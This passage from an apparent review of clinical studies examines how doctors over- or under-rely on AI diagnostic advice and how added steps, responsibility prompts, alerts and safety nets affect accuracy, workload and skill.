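According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the direct comparison between designs supports this only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and their trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly and not significantly lower. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong, though this correlation could mean that sceptical people catch more errors whichever design they use.

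Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also divided participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second fall was not significant. Falls of 20 and 13 points are not very different, so the evidence that forcing helps keen thinkers more is weak. The keen thinkers were also the only group whose trust and liking fell significantly. If doctors resemble them, hospitals can expect complaints even where forcing works.

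### A first answer that gave no protection

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the "update" design with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

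Making people answer first made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the first group followed wrong advice 48% of the time and the second group 35%. This is the opposite of what the researchers predicted, but a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

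Participants' unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. They could have kept that accuracy by ignoring the AI, but they abandoned some of their correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure caused this. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

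The block in which the AI was wrong ten times in a row was an extreme test, and its result is harder to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. Still, the experiment tested forcing directly on people with medical training, and the researchers found no benefit.

### Four X-rays to compare

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians a chest X-ray and the AI's diagnosis. The physicians could check the diagnosis against four other X-rays, already confirmed by physicians as examples of it. The method is called 2-Factor Retrieval because accepting the advice requires both that the software retrieve correct examples and that the clinician recognise the same disease in her own patient's image.

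To use a heat map, the clinician has to work out whether the model had a good reason to respond to the highlighted part of the X-ray. The four examples in 2-Factor Retrieval let her check the diagnosis without judging the model's reasoning. If the software says "collapsed lung", she can look at four collapsed lungs and decide whether her patient's lung looks like them. Most of the systems described in *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, search for past cases that resemble the patient's scan. 2-Factor Retrieval instead selects examples by the AI's diagnosis, so the clinician sees no examples of other possible diagnoses.

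The study included 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four arms, by choosing from a list of 14 options. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and heat map | 2-Factor Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |
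| Overall accuracy, calculated from these | 38% | 52% | 52% | 55% |

(The "No AI" figures are for the same two groups of images, without the advice.)

Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the highest overall accuracy, but that figure covers only images on which the AI was right. The five-point lead over a diagnosis alone on those images is well within the margin of error, with 95% intervals of 57% to 81% and 51% to 76%. The effect of the AI being right or wrong did not differ significantly between the arms.

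The four examples made no difference when the AI was wrong, which is when a method meant to help clinicians verify a diagnosis ought to be useful. The researchers conclude that physicians fell back on their own expertise, because their accuracy was about the same as without AI. But physicians got only 24% of those images right unaided, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change, as did Xu and colleagues' physicians.

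The result was probably weak for two reasons. First, the physicians did not have to compare the images and could ignore them. Second, four pictures of the wrong disease show what that disease looks like but not what else might explain the shadow. Adding examples of the next most likely diagnosis would let a clinician compare two possibilities.

The paper also reports that 2-Factor Retrieval helped most when physicians were unsure. Accuracy at low confidence was about 30% with 2-Factor Retrieval, compared with 15% with a diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. With three X-rays per person in each arm, these subgroups must be small, and the finding needs to be tested in a larger study.

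### A reminder at the moment of disagreement

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling physicians who is responsible changes how they use AI advice. Licensed physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. In every group, they answered first, then saw advice and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if it differed from the advice.

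The control group received no statement about responsibility. The "full responsibility" group read that the physician alone was responsible, and the "equal responsibility" group read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, a prompt appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. It reminded the physician of her responsibility and asked her to verify the diagnosis before deciding.

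| | Control | Full | Equal | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 59.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is ideal) | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.383 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7), which is a large effect for a short prompt. Full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy. Accuracy was lower with equal responsibility, but not significantly (p = 0.07).

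The confidence results are less informative than they look. If the gap of 0.040 between confidence and accuracy were measured case by case, physicians would have to have been almost certain of every right answer and to have known that nearly every wrong one was wrong. Liu and Wu therefore probably compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. On that measure, a physician who is right in seven cases out of ten and always 70% confident scores a perfect 0, even though her confidence does not indicate which three answers are wrong. If physicians were overconfident on average, confidence was about 74% in the control group and 76% in the dynamic group. The gap would then have narrowed because accuracy rose, so it would not be a second benefit.

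The equal and dynamic groups changed their answers about equally often, and both did so more than the control group. But the dynamic group finished 22 points more accurate than the equal group. The dynamic prompt may have made physicians more selective about which advice to accept. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the results don't show whether the prompt reduced overreliance or underreliance. If the model was usually right, it is hard to explain why the equal group, which accepted more of its advice than the control group, was less accurate.

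The prompt combined a reminder of responsibility with an instruction to verify. A fifth group given only the instruction would show whether the reminder affected the result.

The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), matches the paper on the main outcomes but differs on several other points.

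| | Published paper | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105 randomised, 96 analysed | 96 enrolled |
| Dates | December 2025 to January 2026 | First participant on 1 December, ethics approval on 27 December |
| Parties to the responsibility | Clinicians and AI developers | Doctor and AI system |
| Main outcomes | Final accuracy, confidence gap | The same |
| Secondary outcomes | Agreement, changed answers, opinions | None |

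Liu and Wu submitted the ISRCTN registration in April 2026, almost three months after they finished collecting data, so readers can't use it to confirm that they kept to their original plan. They acknowledge the delay and explain that they had filed the plan with another service, AsPredicted, before they started. The enrolment date may be a clerical error, but if it is right, the first physicians took part before the ethics committee approved the study.

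The group sizes are also odd. Liu and Wu report that they used simple randomisation and then excluded nine people who failed attention checks, which left exactly 24 in every group. The chance of 96 people being divided so evenly is only about one in a thousand. The survey platform may have replaced excluded physicians until each group was full, which would be harmless if disclosed, but the paper doesn't describe it. According to the registration, Liu and Wu do not expect to share the individual data, so outsiders will find it hard to check what happened. The 12.5-point gain from a prompt needs to be replicated before a hospital acts on it.

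### Delay and new evidence

A compulsory wait gives the clinician more time but no new information. This can be enough if she already has the information she needs but has not used it. In the meal experiment, the picture contained the answer, and nearly half the people without AI found it even for meals the AI got wrong. For the breathless man whose software suggested pneumonia, a wait helps only if the doctor uses it to consider heart failure or check his ankles for swelling.

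Suppose the software's advice leaves a doctor thinking that pneumonia is twice as likely as heart failure. In the earlier invented figures, swollen ankles were four times as common in breathless patients with heart failure as in other breathless patients. If she then sees that the patient's ankles are swollen, she should consider heart failure twice as likely as pneumonia. A prompt to check the ankles can therefore change a sensible doctor's mind, but a 30-second delay alone gives her no reason to change it.

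Many of the physicians listening to heart sounds had the right answer but did not know that the AI had become unreliable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to give physicians information about an AI's reliability. In their trial, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating that three language models from other families gave the recommendation.

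Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A light that turns red mainly on wrong advice shows physicians when to be sceptical, which a uniform delay cannot do. But half the recommendations were wrong, so anything that made physicians warier in general might also have raised their scores. The trial's abstract doesn't give separate results for right and wrong advice. The other models could share ChatGPT's mistakes, in which case a green light would make a wrong answer more convincing.

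Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, confidence rose but accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

The same researchers got a different result with verbal logic questions from a US law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanation accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answer. Those who saw the explanation also replaced wrong answers with right ones more often, 47.5% of the time compared with 27.5%. Few experiments in this field have improved both rates. The explanations probably helped because readers could check each step of the argument against the question. Doctors can check some clinical advice too,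 such as by looking up a drug dose, but much of it depends on interpreting a scan or a symptom.

Clinicians can also complete a step without doing what it is meant to prompt. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), many of the 12 clinicians observed using language models scanned the output for one confirming detail and moved on. It is easy to treat a "have you considered alternatives?" box the same way, but harder to report a specific finding, such as the state of the ankles, without looking.

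### What an added step costs

The 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's work on 100 X-rays, unless she used it to read the image. Researchers have reported little about how long the other steps take. Solomon and colleagues give no decision times for 2-Factor Retrieval, and Schlicker and colleagues mention longer diagnosis as a drawback of forcing but do not say how much longer. According to the ISRCTN entry, the responsibility experiment took about ten minutes in every group. That leaves less than a minute for each case, including both answers, the AI's reasons and any verification.

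Reviewing AI advice doesn't have to slow work overall. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors with AI decided 12% (about ten seconds) faster, even though they had to review and confirm its output. A quick confirmation may not involve much checking, though. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 clinicians felt less mental workload with an AI they could question, and that the senior ones used the extra time to verify and criticise its output. Neither study tested the effect of a compulsory step, but both suggest that software could save enough effort elsewhere to offset one.

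Habituation is a bigger unknown, because a doctor who sees the same prompt many times a day may learn to dismiss it. Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken their prompt. Their participants saw ten cases in one sitting, Solomon and colleagues' physicians saw three X-rays with 2-Factor Retrieval, and Qazi and colleagues' physicians saw six cases, so none of these experiments can show whether the added step still works after a month.

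Any step that makes clinicians resist advice also risks making them reject good advice. In the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81% in the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who diagnosed first and then saw an AI's suggestions corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The AI would not have been right about all the errors they left uncorrected, but the loss from rejecting good advice could still be large.

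Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Liu and Wu's dynamic prompt does this in a simple way by appearing only when the clinician and the AI disagree. In the invented example of 100 patients, it would appear in 30 cases, with the AI right in 20 and the clinician right in 10. This assumes that when both are wrong they make the same mistake, so the prompt would not appear in those ten cases. If a better AI left only two cases where the clinician alone was right, 20 of the 22 prompts would interrupt her when the advice was correct. A prompt that only made her more cautious would then do more harm than good, but one that led her to check for a deciding symptom could still help in all 22 cases.

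## Evidence from clinics and screening programmes

Studies in clinics and screening programmes can show whether clinicians still respond to an added step after weeks of use, when they have a queue of patients and most have nothing seriously wrong. Two large studies tested software that lets the clinician decide first and interrupts only when it finds a serious problem with the decision. Both reported benefits, but neither compared this protocol with another way of giving the same advice.

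### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record during the visit. It works as follows:

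1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves to another field.
2. The software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average within three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.
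4. She changes her entry or leaves it. If she changes it, the software checks it again.

The developers tried several timings for the feedback. An earlier version gave it when the clinician asked, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. They then ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. A human-first protocol can therefore give its advice too late to be useful, even if the clinician would have accepted it slightly earlier.

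At each stage of a visit, the clinician makes her own entry before AI Consult comments on it. But the visit as a whole is not human-first, because she may already have seen comments on the patient's history and tests by the time she enters a diagnosis.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. For the clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging its alerts without showing them. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from a random sample of visits.

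| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The same tool might achieve less in a clinic with lower error rates, where there is less room for improvement.

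The physicians could rate only what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes. A clinician who examined a patient just as before but wrote more down would have seemed to make fewer errors. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most. The raters also agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

Clinicians did not respond much to the alerts at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the record was still red when last checked. This share began at 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, told them how they ranked against their colleagues and appointed enthusiasts in each clinic. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

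The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from a non-significant 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda also made the software faster and revised its prompts during the first month, so the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they clear is risky because it counts justified overrides as failures. When the last check of the diagnosis was red, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. They still saw no important diagnostic error in more than half of the red cases, so a clinician under pressure to turn every alert green might give up some sound decisions.

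The extra checking also lengthened visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, a much larger increase than a 30-second delay. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

### A trial that followed the patients

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

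Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group.

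The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so AI Consult may have a modest benefit or none. Most errors in primary care also seem to do no visible harm within two weeks. Raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

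Some benefits are too rare for such a trial to measure. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer found a heart murmur in an infant and credited AI Consult, saying she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot establish that she would have missed the murmur without the tool, but a few such cases among thousands of patients could matter a great deal without changing the overall failure rate.

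The trial did confirm the improvement in written records. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), and the result for treatment plans was similar. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient, while running the model cost about $0.04.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which gives an unusually direct view of how clinicians responded to advice:

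| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Panel judged the clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

Underreliance was therefore a bigger problem than overreliance, as it was for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment. The panel judged 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. At least 289 of the unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed part of the advice. The panel members could see the AI's advice when they judged the clinicians, so they may have anchored on it. The sample included only 42 poor alerts, so the review provides little evidence of how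 often clinicians accepted bad advice.

Two differences from the first study may have reduced the tool's effect. The researchers added no incentives to follow the alerts, and the trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Some control clinicians had therefore probably used AI Consult for weeks, and any good habits they kept from it would have made the two groups perform more alike. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians may also have spent less time acting on alerts than in the first study. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda free computing credits and technical advice.

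### A safety net for mammograms

Serious disease is much rarer in breast screening. The German programme uses double reading, in which two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which studied AI in this programme and included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

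The AI calculated a score for every examination before anyone read it. Its software then treated three groups of examinations differently. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and it gave no advice on most of the rest. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used a "safety net":

1. The radiologist reads the mammograms without any marks from the AI.
2. If she records them as suspicious, no alert appears.
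3. If she records them as unsuspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area.
4. She reviews the images and either changes her assessment or rejects the alert.

The protocol is human-first only for the safety net. It is AI-first for examinations tagged "normal", because the radiologist sees the tag before she looks at the images.

In the AI group, the alerts led to the following results:

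| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All examinations in the AI group | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a radiologist recorded "unsuspicious" | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield for a disease so rare among the women screened. Alerts appeared in only one examination in 117, so radiologists had little chance to tire of them. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with a safety-net alert and 30 seconds for those where the AI gave no advice. Even if the alerts caused all the extra time, they would add about a minute per hundred examinations.

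Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. Some might have been found anyway, because an alert required only one radiologist to record "unsuspicious", and the second could still have sent the case to the group discussion. Nobody can yet tell how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cases of underreliance, because some of the women involved may have had cancers that will appear in the next two or three years.

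### Radiologists who chose their cases

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. During the study, the researchers discovered that some radiologists used the AI viewer for the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest. These radiologists had practical reasons for switching. For example, the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The switching gave the AI group more of the easy cases, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

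The new analysis adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same recall rate. The detection result is fairly convincing, since the raw and adjusted figures point in the same direction. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment. The AI group's raw recall rate was higher, even though more of its examinations were tagged as normal, which should have lowered it. This must come mainly from differences between the radiologists who used the AI often and those who seldom did. The researchers ran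 several checks on their method, including one with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and showed none. These checks are reassuring, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

Some of the extra cancers were also less important to find. About 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 0.4 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant.

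Overreliance in PRAIM is most likely on examinations that the software tagged "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or one in about 7,700, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. But a radiologist who noticed something suspicious might have switched to the other viewer before submitting her report, which would have moved that cancer to the control group. With so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

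Eisemann and colleagues say that showing marks only after the first reading limits automation bias. This is plausible, but they had no group that saw the same marks from the start. They also cite two studies in which other protocols raised cancer detection. In MASAI, a randomised trial, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, and detection was about 20% higher. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two readers, and detection was 4% higher, although Sossavi and colleagues found poorer results with an AI first reader in their laboratory study. An accurate AI may therefore help under several protocols, and PRAIM cannot show that the safety net is the best one.

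Neither PRAIM nor the Penda studies tested contrastive or two-sided explanations. PRAIM's safety net marks an area without giving reasons to think it is cancer rather than something harmless. AI Consult, the tool used in the Penda studies, comes closer because a red alert gives a reason to doubt what the clinician has just entered. But its instructions require only a colour, a reason and an action, not a comparison of two diagnoses. The researchers also did not vary the explanations, so we cannot tell from their results whether the reasons had any effect beyond that of the interruption.

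### Skill after months of use

Clinicians who come to depend on software may do worse when they have to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. The researchers compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

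A drop of this size would matter to patients, but the study was not randomised. According to the review, the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The mix of patients is a particular concern because, after AI was introduced, the centres used it for only some colonoscopies. If patients at higher risk of adenomas were more likely to get AI, the remaining examinations would find fewer adenomas even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

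Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed, covering 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is simpler than counting those that found an adenoma because it does not require laboratory confirmation.

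| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Their rate afterwards was about the same as at the start once the analysis accounted for who performed the examinations (odds ratio 1.03), although the unadjusted rate was higher. Three endoscopists with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period. The inexperienced group had also gained more than a year of experience since the start, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

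For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. These endoscopists also detected no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case their skill would have been unlikely to decline.

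The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on a day without them, then recover the habit of searching actively after a few weeks. That recovery would be too slow to help a hospital that uses AI every day if the software suddenly failed.

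Other evidence is also mixed or weak. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although growing experience could again have offset a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures when working independently. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two unusually good trainees could have produced the result.

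At Penda, the share of visits with at least one part of the record rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid triggering alerts. They may have become better at treating patients, at writing notes that GPT-4o would not flag, or both. Buçinca and colleagues measured what crowd workers had gained from contrastive explanations by testing them without AI help, but the Penda clinicians kept the tool throughout. Switching the alerts off for a few weeks would have shown how much they had learned.

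None of these studies can show whether human-first protocols protect skill better than AI-first ones. The colonoscopy systems mark growths while the doctor is still searching. A fair test would give two groups of doctors the same software, showing marks immediately to one group and only after their own search to the other, and then measure how both perform without it.

### Watching for deference after deployment

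Software's accuracy can also change when it is used at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites that did not affect patients' care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI called an examination suspicious. When AI is used as a safety net, an outdated threshold could give radiologists too many false alarms or fail to alert them to cancers.

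Monitoring the software alone would not show whether clinicians had stopped thinking for themselves. Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose that the software sometimes withhold its output until the clinician has entered a brief answer of her own, such as her leading diagnosis, a dangerous alternative she must not miss, and her confidence. The software would then show its advice and record what she changed. It would ask for this answer in high-risk cases and a random sample of routine ones, and she could skip it in an emergency.

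This would let a hospital calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from ordinary work, once it knew the right answers. Angioni and Di Bello also want hospitals to review cases in which clinicians accepted the AI's advice, because an audit of overrides would miss wrong diagnoses on which the clinician and the AI agreed. They have not tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that hospitals would need to study the extra workload and whether the questions change how clinicians behave. If clinicians think harder whenever the software asks for their answer, they will appear less deferential in the sample than they usually are.

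AI Consult already collects some of these data, because it can store what a clinician entered before an alert and what she left in the record afterwards. But reviewing only the red alerts would miss cases where the software wrongly raised no concern. In the first Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green.

A hospital needs a larger sample when errors are rarer. At the error rate of Penda's control group, 500 randomly sampled visits would include about 170 diagnostic errors, enough to learn something about how clinicians use advice. In PRAIM, a random sample of one in 20 of the AI group's "normal" examinations would have covered about 7,700 women and probably only one of the cancers that radiologists found. A screening programme would do better to mix old mammograms with known cancers into the worklist, including some that the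 AI had tagged as normal, and count how many of those cancers its radiologists still find.

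## Interviews, surveys and mock juries

A protocol only works if clinicians are willing to use it, so researchers often ask them what they want from the software. Many want it to contrast the AI's advice with the usual treatment. In one study, nearly all also said they would rather decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

### The standard of care as a comparison

Jacobs, He and colleagues interviewed 14 primary care clinicians about software for choosing antidepressants (*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, 2021). Ten took part in the first round and eight in the second, with four in both. In half-hour sessions, the clinicians commented on a prototype that showed a fictional patient.

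The first version predicted how likely the patient was to stop treatment early and charted the items in her record that had most influenced the prediction. One clinician found these items "a little random" and could not see how they would change the treatment. The clinicians also said appointments were too short to decide whether to trust each prediction. They preferred to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on randomised trials and their colleagues' experience. This preference poses a problem for the theory behind contrastive explanations, which relies on clinicians evaluating each piece of advice.

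The second version replaced the chart with a link to information about how researchers had validated the model, and showed the antidepressants side by side. When the model's output conflicted with guidelines or their own knowledge, clinicians became confused and often abandoned its advice. The researchers concluded that explanations should appear on request and contrast the AI's recommendation with the current standard of care.

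Such a contrast would be most useful when the advice is unusual, since a doctor learns little from advice that matches the guideline. But the guideline has to be specific enough to serve as a foil. A widely used Canadian guideline sorts 25 antidepressants into first-, second- and third-line treatments. Software could explain why it recommends a second-line drug over a first-line one, but the ranking would not help it explain a choice between two first-line drugs.

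The interviews also cannot show whether the clinicians were right to abandon unusual advice, because the researchers did not score their decisions. In a separate experiment, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*) gave 220 clinicians written cases with and without an AI's recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, measured against a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Comparing the recommendations with guidelines might help more, but the interviews did not test that.

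US physicians asked for much the same thing in a more recent study, *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 19 physicians a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. All 19 wanted to compare its advice with guidelines and published research, and several also wanted their own hospital's rules, which sometimes differ from national ones. All but one said they would review the patient's information, reach their own decision and check it against guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation.

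The physicians who preferred the human-first order had never used the tool. The eight sleep scorers in Kraft and colleagues' experiment had tried both orders, and six of them preferred to have the AI's help from the start. But the tasks were very different, and a scorer with hours of recordings to mark has more reason to want help early than a physician choosing one drug.

### Something to check

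Different methods for working out which data influenced a model's output can also give conflicting explanations of that output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem. They used two real examples from a model that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In one example, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors did.

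The clinicians were not very concerned that the explanations conflicted, provided the alert was accurate. They saw an alert as a reason to examine the patient, and one nurse said she would take it seriously even if the explanation was poor. But clinicians cannot know whether an alert is accurate when they first read it. Every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert. The car buyers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also largely ignored conflicting evidence, including when the overall advice was wrong.

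Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. This is reasonable if their thinking is usually sound, but it gives no protection when the clinician and the software make the same mistake.

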